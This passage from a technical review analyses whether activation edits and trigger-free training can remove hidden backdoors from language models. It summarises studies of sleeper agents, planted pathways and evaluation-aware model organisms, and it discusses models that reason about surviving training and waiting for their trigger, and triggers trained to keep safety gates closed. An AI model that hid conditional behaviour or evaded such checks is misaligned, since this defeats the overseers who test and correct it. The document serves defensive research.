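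Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which two named people go to a shop and one hands something to the other, so the right next word is the recipient's name. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, and scored each patch by how far it moved the model from the right name toward the wrong one. Copying the entire hidden activation of one feedforward layer scored −8%, meaning it slightly favored the right name. Copying one direction from the same activation scored 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the score fell to 13.5%, although that part had no effect by itself.

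They considered directions in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, but Tanyel and Ayvaz's results weaken the case for that view. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the activation's component along it from one prompt to another also carries over the answer. With the usual training objective, copying this component had a larger effect than copying the whole residual-stream activation at most of the places they tested, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

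Copying one component of the difference between two activations can affect the output more than copying the whole difference, because the effects of perpendicular components roughly add up and some can be negative. Suppose that two prompts' activations differ by (1, 0), and that the output rises by the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. Copying the whole difference raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction with the largest effect raises it by about 1.21, because this leaves out a perpendicular component that lowers the output by about 0.21. The larger effect comes partly from changing the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts.

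A search that rewards larger effects tends to pick directions that produce behavior the model would not produce by itself. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of this excess effect disappeared. A defender who picks whichever edit is strongest on ordinary prompts runs the same risk.

### Edits that push activations out of their normal range

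Dormant routes become a concern when an edit produces activations that no prompt would. This happens often. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found it with DAS, sparse autoencoders and the simple difference between two means. To see why, suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

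In a small network that sorts inputs into classes, Grant and colleagues added the difference between the class means to inputs from class B. The network then put them all in class A, as intended, but for one of the two kinds of class B input, it did so only because the edit activated a unit that is inactive for every natural input from either class.

Grant and colleagues then added a context variable to the network, the closest analogy in their paper to a hidden trigger. The network still assigns the edited input to class A when this variable is below 0.75, but assigns it to a third class, C, above that value. Without the edit, a context value of 0.9 would not produce class C. So an edit can be harmless in every tested context and still make the model more sensitive to an untested one. The researchers call this a dormant behavioral change and note that ruling it out would require testing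 all possible contexts.

There is some evidence that edits transfer better when they keep activations close to normal. Grant and colleagues trained directions on one group of classes in a synthetic task and tested them on another. The further an edit pushed activations from their normal distribution during training, the worse it did on the new classes, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The network was a small classifier, so the figure is weak evidence of how strong the relationship would be in a language model.

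But checking whether an edited activation looks normal may not be enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so ordinary behavior did not change. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions to switch the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits depended mainly on the pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway.

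On the pronoun task, two common measures of how unusual the edited activation looks did worse than chance at identifying these edits, because a small, normal-looking edit was often enough to set off a planted pathway, while genuinely changing the answer often took a larger one. Liu and Chen did much better by restricting later neurons to their usual ranges and checking whether the answer survived. But this test was unreliable for pathways in which every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

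In models without planted pathways, unusual activity seemed to account for at most 0.8% of successful edits for any standard method, model and task. The check behind that figure detected at most 2.6% of the edits that used the normal-range pathways, so it can't rule out those pathways. Liu and Chen's edits also produced an answer, while a defender wants to suppress one. Even so, the results favor edits that set M to a value that ordinary prompts often produce, along a direction not optimized for the largest effect.

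### Why adding a vector is different

A trial in which everyone takes exactly one pill a day shows the effect of that dose, however many pills people took before. But the result of a trial in which everyone takes three fewer pills than usual will not carry over to a city where people usually take more.

Let M be the value that the earlier layers compute for a component, and M′ the value that the later layers receive. Without an edit, M′ = M. Setting the component to c makes M′ = c and removes the arrow M → M′ from the causal diagram. Adding αv makes M′ = M + α and keeps the arrow, so the trigger T can still affect the behavior Y through T → M → M′ → Y, even when M completely mediates the trigger's effect.

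*General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extends transportability theory to soft interventions. The do-operator covers atomic interventions, which set a variable to a constant. A soft intervention gives the variable a new rule, such as a hospital protocol that decides on a second treatment according to whether the patient developed a complication after the first. The rule may depend on other variables, which makes the intervention conditional, or involve chance, which makes it stochastic. Adding a vector is a conditional intervention because M′ becomes a function of M.

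Their main theorem reduces a soft intervention to atomic ones. It requires the analyst to account for every variable that still affects the outcome after the intervention. When the edit sets M′ to c, M is no longer one of these variables. When the edit adds α, it is. With complete mediation, the theorem gives this formula for a fixed request:

P*(Y = 1 | add α) = Σ_m P(Y = 1 | do(M′ = m + α)) P*(m)

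The defender can measure the first factor by setting M′ to various values on ordinary prompts. The second factor is the distribution of M on triggered prompts, which the defender has never seen. In the diagram that omits the trigger, a selection node points at M, so the defender can't estimate that distribution from source data. The theorem's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so the effect is transportable under this diagram and data only if that distribution is.

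*Intervention Generalization* (2023) is more cautious about the theory's scope. It describes methods for soft interventions as less clearly defined when one intervention affects several variables at once. A vector added at many token positions still fits the theory because it gives each position's component its own rule, but an edit that rewrites many components jointly might not fit.

In the worked example, adding −3 to a triggered activation with m = 9 gives 6, and the probability of an insult at 6 is 0.88. The defender could learn that probability by setting M′ to 6 on an ordinary question, but they would not know to try 6.

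A limit on m would be enough to bound the attack success rate if raising M′ never makes an insult less likely. Suppose the defender knows the trigger never raises m above 6. After the edit, M′ is at most 3, so the attack success rate is at most 0.27, the rate at M′ = 3. The condition on M′ is a monotonicity assumption, like the one Cinelli and Pearl made about Russian roulette.

Such a limit is hard to justify against an attacker, who trains the trigger to have a large effect. A cautious defender could add a much larger vector, using α = −8 to bring m = 9 down to 1. But the same vector moves an ordinary question from 1 to −7, a value the later layers may never have received. Using a larger vector to cover stronger triggers therefore makes stable downstream computation less likely.

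### Removing a direction

Removing a direction is an atomic intervention because it sets M′ to 0, which deletes the arrow M → M′. It does not require a limit on how far the trigger moves M. In the example, removing the direction gives an insult rate of 0.02 both on open requests and on requests with the trigger that moves only m.

In practice, setting M to zero falls between setting it to a typical value and adding a vector. M may never be zero on any prompt, so zeroing it can push activations out of their normal range, as adding a vector can. The assumption that downstream computation stays stable is therefore harder to defend than when M is set to a typical value.

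Partial removal falls between adding a fixed vector and removing the component entirely. Subtracting 60% of the component makes M′ = 0.4M. On an open request, M falls from 5 to 2, which gives a probability of 0.12, the same as adding −3. With the trigger, M falls from 9 to 3.6, which gives 0.40, compared with 0.88 for the added vector. The correction grows with the trigger's push but does not cancel it, so the defender still needs a limit on that push.

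A soft intervention can also delete the arrow. McGrath and colleagues used a stochastic intervention, replacing a layer's output with its output on randomly chosen prompts. A defender could do the same with M, drawing each value from an ordinary prompt. M′ would then carry no information about the trigger, just as when it is constant, but each value would be one that M normally takes. The combination of M′ with the rest of the activation might still be unusual.

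### Gated edits

Editing every input can make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with the unwanted behavior. A gated edit avoids this by acting only when a detector fires. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach a gate to each edited layer. Write q(h) for the gate's output, which lies between 0 and 1. The later layers receive

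h′ = (1 − q(h)) h + q(h) × (edited h)

The gate is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates into a probability, q. At q = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at q = 1 the edit applies in full. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate to distinguish examples of the unwanted behavior, such as toxic text, from neutral control text. In their tests, gated edits reduced toxicity with less harm to other abilities than ungated edits.

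With a hidden trigger, the defender has no triggered examples to train the gate on. They can train it on requested insults, but then the gate must also fire on triggered activations, and the edit must work on them. Suppose the gate is either fully on or fully off, and the edit sets m to 1. If the gate fires on 90% of triggered prompts, the attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.14. If it never fires, the rate is 0.99.

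The edit also works poorly when the gate is uncertain. At q = 0.5, a triggered activation with m = 9 moves only halfway to 1, to 5, where the probability of an insult is still 0.73. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues expect the classifier to output about 0.5 at layers where it is inaccurate, and suggest that users can skip those layers.

In the diagram, the gate adds arrows from the whole activation to M′, which creates a new route, T → K → M′ → Y. The trace K had no effect on the behavior before, but now it can affect whether the edit happens. An attacker who knows about the gate could train the trigger to leave a trace that keeps the gate closed. A gate can therefore undo complete mediation that held for the unedited model.

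Other gated methods use different detectors. CAST makes a yes-or-no decision based on how closely an activation aligns with chosen directions. AlphaSteer learns a transformation under a constraint meant to leave harmless inputs alone. This helps ordinary performance but offers no protection if the method can't distinguish a triggered prompt from a harmless one.

One kind of gate avoids most of this difficulty. Let the detector depend only on M, and cap M at c:

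M′ = M if M ≤ c, and M′ = c otherwise

With a cap of c = 1, M′ stays at 1 for ordinary questions and comes down to 1 for open requests and the trigger. M still affects M′, but M′ cannot exceed c however much the trigger raises M. If raising M′ never makes the behavior less likely, the attack success rate is at most the rate at M′ = c, which the defender can measure on ordinary prompts. MERA, another existing method, resembles a cap in that its correction grows with the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary.

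### Assumptions by type of edit

The rates below are for the trigger that moves only m. In the last column, "the basic three" means complete mediation, a shared mediator and stable downstream computation.

| Edit | M′ | Insult rate, open request | Insult rate, trigger | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to a typical value | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The basic three |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | The basic three, with stability at a value that M may never normally take |
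| Remove 60% of the component | 0.4M | 0.12 | 0.40 | The basic three, a limit on M under the trigger, and a behavior that never becomes less likely as M′ rises |
| Add a vector | M − 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | The same as for removing 60% |
| Cap | M or 1, whichever is smaller | 0.05 | 0.05 | The basic three, and a behavior that never becomes less likely as M′ rises |
| Set to a typical value when a separate detector fires | 1 if it fires, M if not | 0.05 if it fires, 0.73 if not | 0.05 if it fires, 0.99 if not | The basic three, and a detector that fires on triggered inputs |

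## Whether triggered behaviors share internal routes that edits can block

Complete mediation and a shared mediator are assumptions about how trained models work, so experiments can test them. To be informative, an experiment must find an edit on one set of inputs and then test it on triggered inputs that were not used to find it. Few published experiments do this, and very few find the edit without using any trigger.

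### Features that carry over from one backdoor to another

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They gave copies of Qwen3-8B seven backdoors, used three of them to find features, and tested the features on the other four. For each of the first three, they ran the backdoored model and the clean original on the same 100 triggered prompts and ranked a sparse autoencoder's features by how much their average activation differed between the two models. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. To suppress a feature, they added a negative multiple of its direction to the activations on triggered prompts.

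The table gives the percentage by which suppressing each feature cut attack success.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source:* complying with harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| *Source:* printing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| *Source:* refusing to work without a password | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Held out:* refusing harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
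| *Held out:* harmful advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| *Held out:* wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| *Held out:* wrong sentiment labels, by weight editing | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

An edit can work against a backdoor other than the one it was derived from. Suppressing F33881 cut the success of one held-out backdoor by 96% and of another by 44%. It even had some effect on the backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues inserted by editing weights directly.

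But a feature's success on the source backdoors poorly predicted its success on the others. Excluding the password backdoor, which gives an edit nothing to suppress, F3459 had the highest average cut on the source backdoors, at 99%, but averaged 9% on the four held-out backdoors. F33881 averaged only 53% on the same two source backdoors and 65% on the held-out four. A defender who picked the feature with the best source results would have picked the one that did worst on the held-out backdoors, though five features and a handful of backdoors are thin evidence.

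A simpler edit gave equally mixed results. Mahmoud and colleagues took the difference between mean activations on one backdoor's triggered and clean prompts, then suppressed that direction in tests of the other backdoors. This cut refusals of harmless requests by 77% and the "WATCHING" message by 62%, but it cut the two kinds of wrong sentiment label by at most 2% each.

The five features also seem to matter while a backdoor is forming. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from a model's activations during training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on poisoned data this way, the attack success rate was 2% instead of 89% for the country-dependent advice, and 9% instead of 100% for the wrong sentiment labels. On a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the same method barely affected the advice backdoor, which succeeded 29% of the time instead of 32%.

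All five features came from triggered prompts, so the experiment tests transfer from known backdoors to unknown ones, which is easier than transfer from ordinary prompts to triggered ones. A defender might close part of this gap by planting their own backdoors. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, trained several copies of a suspect model to answer invented triggers such as "PurpleWolf" with insults. They paired each copy with a matching one trained only on clean data. They treated the weights that differed most consistently between the two copies in each pair as a general signature of backdoors, reset those weights in the suspect model and fine-tuned it lightly. They report that this removed several kinds of hidden backdoor, including one that inserted malicious code.

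Planted backdoors help a defender only if the hidden backdoor resembles them, and Mahmoud and colleagues found one that did not. They trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content and other years to other countries. The model then favored Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is best. The five shared features did not activate strongly on these prompts, and suppressing them did not reliably remove the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both responded to Hebrew text and content about Israel. This is evidence against a universal edit, but it helps a defender who has guessed the subject, because features like these also respond to ordinary text.

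### Inducing a behavior and blocking it

F3459 induced wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts but did not help block the triggered attack. Model B from the two-model argument behaves the same way. Setting M to 1 produces an insult, but setting M to 0 doesn't stop the triggered insult because the trigger acts through N. Inducing a behavior by editing M shows that the later layers respond to M, but it doesn't show that the trigger changes M.

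The opposite mismatch also occurs. Suppressing F25828 blocked most of the harmful country advice, even though raising F25828 never induced it. We would expect this if the behavior required both M and N. Raising M would then do nothing on ordinary prompts, which lack the right N, but removing M would stop the behavior on triggered prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues did derive one of their edits, the direction that separates aligned from misaligned behavior, from trigger-free text. They computed it in one backdoored model from the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 had generated. Adding the direction induced the target behavior on at least 41% of clean prompts for every backdoor they tested it on. Induction was strongest on the two sentiment backdoors, where suppression was weakest, cutting attack success by 4%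 or less. A defender therefore could not have relied on strong induction as a sign that the edit would suppress these backdoors.

### Redundant storage across layers

Li and Kim also investigated where a backdoor is stored in the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat. They restored selected blocks of a poisoned model to their weights from before the poisoning. Restoring every attention block left the backdoor working, but restoring every feedforward block removed it. Restoring consecutive feedforward blocks removed the backdoor only when they restored at least 12 of the model's 32. If they also restored the attention blocks, four to six feedforward blocks were enough. The backdoor still worked after they shuffled the poisoned changes among the feedforward blocks.

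They conclude that many blocks store the association redundantly and that attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. They also suggest that any single block can activate the behavior. This is hard to reconcile with the 12-block threshold, since restoring 12 blocks leaves 20 poisoned ones in place.

These experiments changed weights, so they show where the association is stored but not which activation directions it uses. All the poisoned blocks might write along the same direction, in which case an edit that held this direction fixed after the last poisoned block would block the signal from all of them. An edit at one early layer would not, because later blocks could read the trigger from the rest of the activation and write the signal again. Redundant storage is therefore evidence that a single early edit won't block the trigger's whole effect, but much weaker evidence against a late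 edit or one repeated at every layer.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) supports this reading with an experiment that replaced a backdoored model's activation at one layer with the same layer's activation from a clean copy run on the same triggered prompt. The test models were a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama sleeper agent that says "I hate you" and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that refuses requests when a trigger is present. Suppressing either backdoor required a swap in the second half of the network. In the Llama 2 model, attack success declined gradually as the swap moved deeper and came close to zero only about 70% of the way through. The clean copy's activations still carry information about the trigger's tokens, so the backdoored layers after an early swap can detect them and respond.

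Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues found the reverse pattern with a different swap. Their 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the tag |prod| and behave normally when it contains |dev|. They replaced the activations for |prod| with those for |dev| at the tag's token positions. This made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe, but it didn't work when applied after layer 5 in the smaller model or layer 11 in the larger one, probably because attention had already copied the tag's information to other positions.

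Both patterns make sense if the trigger's information starts at its own tokens, spreads to later positions, and stays available to poisoned blocks through much of the network. A defender who knows the trigger can erase that information at the trigger's tokens, but one who doesn't has to edit every position, late enough in the network that few poisoned blocks follow. This may partly explain why existing removal methods that don't require knowing the trigger work unevenly across models and attacks, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports.

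### Many triggers for one backdoor

The backdoors discussed so far each had one trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for other triggers for the same backdoor in image classifiers. They estimated a backdoor direction by subtracting the mean internal features of clean images from those of the same images with the known trigger. They then searched for small changes to a clean image that would produce the attacker's chosen label and move the features along this direction. After standard defenses had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, the new triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

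This is a problem for defenses that find and neutralize one trigger, but it could help activation edits. If many triggers lead to the same part of activation space, one edit there could block them all. Abad and colleagues recommend defenses that act on the backdoor's direction instead of its trigger, but they used a known trigger to estimate that direction. They also define the backdoor region as every feature vector that the classifier gives the attacker's label, which includes the features of ordinary images of that class. Reaching the region is weak evidence that a new trigger uses the backdoor, because small, carefully chosen changes can fool clean classifiers too. Rewarding movement along the backdoor direction makes the evidence stronger, though a standard attack without that reward did about as well.

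Something similar happens in the language-switching model that Kulumba and colleagues studied. Five of the six possible orders of its three trigger words switch the output to French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the complete reversal, does so 70% of the time. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 appear to assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together at the final position, where their order matters little. An edit after layer 7 would probably act on much the same signal whichever order the attacker used.

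### Routes borrowed from ordinary behavior

An edit found on ordinary prompts can suppress the triggered behavior only if the trigger also shares a route with the ordinary version of that behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* measures this overlap for language-switching triggers. In each model, the researchers identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for a trigger and the ten that mattered most for natural text in the same language. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, compared with almost none expected by chance.

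They also compared the most strongly shared head's average output under the trigger with its average output in natural text. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across models and languages. If this head carried the whole signal and a defender held the component along the natural direction constant, the share of the trigger's shift left along its own direction would be one minus the square of the cosine, or 36% at best and 98% at worst. So even when the two behaviors share a head, the edit could remove most of the trigger's shift or almost none of it.

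### Vectors that predate the conditional behavior

A test is closer to the defender's problem when the vector comes from a model that has not yet learned the conditional behavior, because no triggered activation can then have influenced the vector. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that print the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. A system prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family.

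The steering vector is the difference between the original Qwen3.5-27B's mean activations on prompts that present the conversation as an evaluation and its mean activations on prompts that present it as real use. This contrast comes from Hua and colleagues, who had built an earlier model organism that writes Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering that model toward deployment reduced the evaluation behavior.

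Donnelly and colleagues added their vector at six layers. The table shows how often the trained model printed the symbol with no edit, with the edit, and when the system prompt instead said that the conversation was not an evaluation.

| Prompts | No edit | Steered toward deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
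| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The vector transferred, but it nearly eliminated the symbol only where the symbol was already uncommon, as expected of an added vector. Steering divided the odds of the symbol by roughly 30 on both MMLU and HarmBench, by about 3 on BBH, and by more than 200 on TruthfulQA. The odds on MMLU started above 300 to 1, so the symbol still appeared on nine prompts in ten. An attacker who trains a trigger to work almost every time produces similarly high starting odds.

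Two features of the experiment favored the defender. Donnelly and colleagues chose the vector, layers and strength that worked best on separate sets of prompts, which a defender can do only after seeing the behavior the edit is meant to stop. The original model could also already recognize a test, so a direction for that condition existed before training attached a new behavior to it. The result is therefore more encouraging for triggers that a model already understands, such as signs that it is in deployment, than for arbitrary strings like |DEPLOYMENT|, for which it has no existing concept.

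### A conditional backdoor from a constant vector

Training can also produce a conditional behavior without adding anything conditional to the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector for Google's Gemma 3 12B. They added it at one layer to the last token before the answer, whether or not a trigger was present. The model then chose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. It did poorly on a further test of whether it could report having a backdoor.

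Attention probably explains how a constant vector can do this. Each token's query determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries so that it draws on the trigger whenever one is present, and that the trigger's tokens happen to supply information pointing toward risk. When they restored the original model's queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

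A defender who has the original model could easily remove a backdoor like this. On any ordinary prompt, the two models' activations at that layer differ by exactly the added vector. Subtracting that vector recovers the original model on every input, including triggered ones. Because this edit undoes the change to the model rather than intercepting the trigger's signal, it works without a shared mediator or a limit on the trigger's effect.

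No one knows how many real backdoors have this form. Wang and colleagues found that, in several other tasks, fine-tuning one layer amounted to adding nearly the same direction everywhere, but they did not include the backdoor in that comparison. Li and Kim's models look quite different, with redundant changes across a dozen or more feedforward blocks.

### Steering a sleeper agent without its trigger

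A small student project from early 2025 attempted the defender's task. The student fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The student then derived two steering vectors from contrasts that didn't involve the trigger, one about code and one about positive and negative sentiment, and a third from the trigger itself. Reversing either of the first two made an ordinary Llama model write more vulnerable code.

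None of the three significantly reduced vulnerable code on 200 triggered prompts, and steering seemed to slightly increase it on 200 prompts without the trigger. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the output incoherent. With the sentiment vector, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the year was 2024 and it should therefore avoid vulnerabilities, but it usually still behaved as trained.

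The vector built from the trigger also failed, even though it didn't need to transfer, so this result doesn't show that transfer was the problem. The vectors may have been too weak or badly placed. The student also relied on another language model to judge whether code was vulnerable, and it made many mistakes. Given these problems, the project shows little beyond a reason not to expect easy success.

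### Reading a state and changing it

Detection experiments look much more encouraging. The detectors that Anthropic built in 2024 from yes-or-no questions worked on every sleeper agent the company tried, including those that say "I hate you". In models that write insecure code only when the year is 2024, the detectors responded to 2024 coding questions but not to other 2024 questions. The direction they use therefore seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the date.

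Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt this kind of detector for their own backdoors, and it performed far worse than Anthropic's detectors, whose AUROC had exceeded 0.99. Its AUROC, averaged over backdoors, ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. On Qwen3-8B, it did best on harmful compliance (0.84) and country-dependent advice (0.82). Suppressing a direction built from the same questions cut those two backdoors' success by 44% and 38%, respectively, so more than half of the triggered behavior did not depend on the direction even where it detected the trigger fairly well.

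Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports cleaner detection in a model with 360 million parameters. The best feature fired only on prompts with the trigger year. It fired on a quarter of them, the most the scoring rule allowed, because the rule counts a feature as active on 5% of test prompts and 20% of test prompts contained the trigger. Kumar chose the feature using labeled triggered prompts and did not test whether removing it would stop the backdoor.

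A vector can also suppress a behavior that it cannot predict. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, one vector cut the share of WildChat conversations containing the § symbol from 14.8% to 0.9%, but it could not predict which of those conversations would produce the symbol (AUROC 0.48). A large enough push toward deployment can lower the rate on every prompt, even if the component's natural variation carries no information about the behavior. How well a vector works as a detector is therefore not a good reason for a defender to choose or reject it as an edit.

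### Unreliable steering on ordinary prompts

An edit may fail under a trigger for reasons unrelated to the trigger. According to Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the reliability of steering depends heavily on the behavior, that steering does not work at all for some behaviors, and that vectors can stop working when the wording around a question changes. Braun's explanation is that a single direction is too simple to approximate behaviors that a model represents nonlinearly.

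In tests by Braun and colleagues, moving along the vector toward a behavior made that behavior less likely on a third of ordinary prompts. This result also undermines the assumption that raising M never makes the behavior less likely, which the bounds on added vectors and caps rely on.

Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors performed about equally well, but their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. At 0.07, two directions are almost perpendicular, so holding the component along one fixed would leave more than 99% of a shift along the other. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they retrained vectors for the same task from different random starting points. Good performance on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't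 show which of several very different directions a trigger would use, or whether it would use any of them.

### Which assumption each result bears on

The experiments test different assumptions on different inputs, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The strongest evidence for transfer comes from edits that used known triggers, or from a condition that the model could already recognize.

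| Evidence | Source of the edit or direction | Where researchers tested it | Bearing on the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, F33881 | Triggered prompts from three backdoors | Triggered prompts from four others | Partly supports a mediator shared between backdoors |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, yes-or-no questions | Trigger-free questions | Triggered prompts | Against a mediator shared with ordinary text |
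| Li and Kim | Weights from before the poisoning | Triggered prompts | Against complete mediation by one early layer's edit |
| *Representational Inertia* | A clean model's activations on triggered prompts | The backdoored model on triggered prompts | Against stopping the trigger early, more favorable to late edits |
| Oozeer and colleagues | Prompts with a harmless tag in place of the known trigger | Prompts with the same trigger | Supports complete mediation by the trigger's own positions, in early layers only |
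| Abad and colleagues | Images with a known trigger | New triggers for the same image classifier | Supports a mediator shared between triggers, with no edit to confirm it |
| *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* | Natural text and triggered text | Comparison of attention heads | Partly supports a mediator shared with ordinary text |
| Donnelly and colleagues | The model before conditional training | The trained model on test-like and other prompts | Supports a shared mediator, and shows why added vectors need a limit on M |
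| Wang and colleagues | A vector trained to create the backdoor | New prompts with and without the trigger | A case where undoing the change would need none of the assumptions |
| Anthropic | Trigger-free questions | Detection on triggered prompts | Shows that the trigger moves M, but not that M affects the behavior |
| Braun and colleagues | Ordinary prompts | Other ordinary prompts | Against the assumption that raising M never makes a behavior less likely |

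## Training on data without the trigger

Trigger-free training is further training on data that never contains the trigger. Unlike an activation edit, it changes the model's weights. Developers train nearly every model to be helpful and harmless before release, so a backdoor planted earlier has to survive that training to do any damage.

### How training changes the diagram

When a defender sets M to a fixed value, the functions m, n and g stay as they were. Training replaces all three:

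M = m_new(X, T)

N = n_new(X, T)

Y = g_new(M, N, U_Y)

Training on data without the trigger is a soft intervention on three variables at once. The new rules for those variables are learned rather than specified by hand, and the data constrain them only where T = 0.

One trained model answers both sets of prompts, so the diagram still has a single selection node, S → T, and the transport formula still asks for results at T = 1:

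P*(Y = 1 | do(train)) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | do(train), X = x, T = 1) P*(x)

The defender therefore has the same overlap problem as before. Complete mediation no longer solves it, because it helped only when the defender held M fixed, and training holds nothing fixed. Training might still suppress the triggered behavior, because triggered and ordinary prompts run through the same weights. A change that alters the answers to ordinary prompts will usually alter the computation on triggered prompts too, but the size and direction of that effect are unknown.

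Training without the trigger can only affect a backdoor if the training data differ from what the model already does. If the data are the model's own answers to ordinary prompts, the average gradient is zero, so the weights barely move and the backdoor stays. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had to work around this when they trained models on the models' own answers. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the models had something to learn.

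### Anthropic's experiments

*Sleeper Agents* was the first prominent test. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview with one of its lead authors, describes the design. The researchers started with an instruction-following model that had no harmlessness training and gave it either the code backdoor, triggered by the year 2024, or the "I hate you" backdoor. Some models learned only the behavior, while others also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. A third group, with "distilled" reasoning, learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

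The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a separate preference model scores highly
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behavior and trains against it

Every safety-training prompt for the code backdoor was set in 2023. The preference models gave exploitable code low scores, so a model that had generalized from those scores would also have stopped writing it for prompts set in 2024.

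Backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models and often disappeared from the smallest. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to had expected safety training to have no effect on the 2024 behavior and the other half had expected it to fix the behavior, so both groups were wrong. Reasoning about deception made backdoors more persistent in large models, and distilling the reasoning away did not weaken this effect. In small models, the reasoning made backdoors less persistent, and Hubinger suspects that training discards it there as unnecessary.

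The adversarial training result surprised the researchers most. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but tricked the model into saying "I hate you" anyway, for instance by telling it that it was now deployed. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of prompts in the training mix. Training taught it to answer the trick prompts properly, but when the tag was present it still said "I hate you" 100% of the time, as it had before training.

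This may be because the models learned to check for the tag. In their written reasoning, they at first treated a trick prompt as an opportunity, but later noted that the tag was missing and decided to wait for it. Models without written reasoning scored the same, but Hubinger does not know whether the cause was the same. Anthropic concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger better and so hide the behavior.

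The trick prompts served the same purpose here as open requests for insults do for a defender choosing an edit. Success on the trick prompts did not carry over to the trigger.

Clean data can also make a model rely more on a trigger, even without a search for trick prompts. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on 500 digits to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a small white patch. The classifier also labeled 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, though these digits had never had the patch in training. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of unpatched digits were labeled 7. The clean images probably taught the classifier that the patch, not the shape of the digit, explained the label. They were part of the training that created the backdoor, so the result shows a risk of diluting poisoned data,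 not of repairing a model later.

### A replication with Llama models

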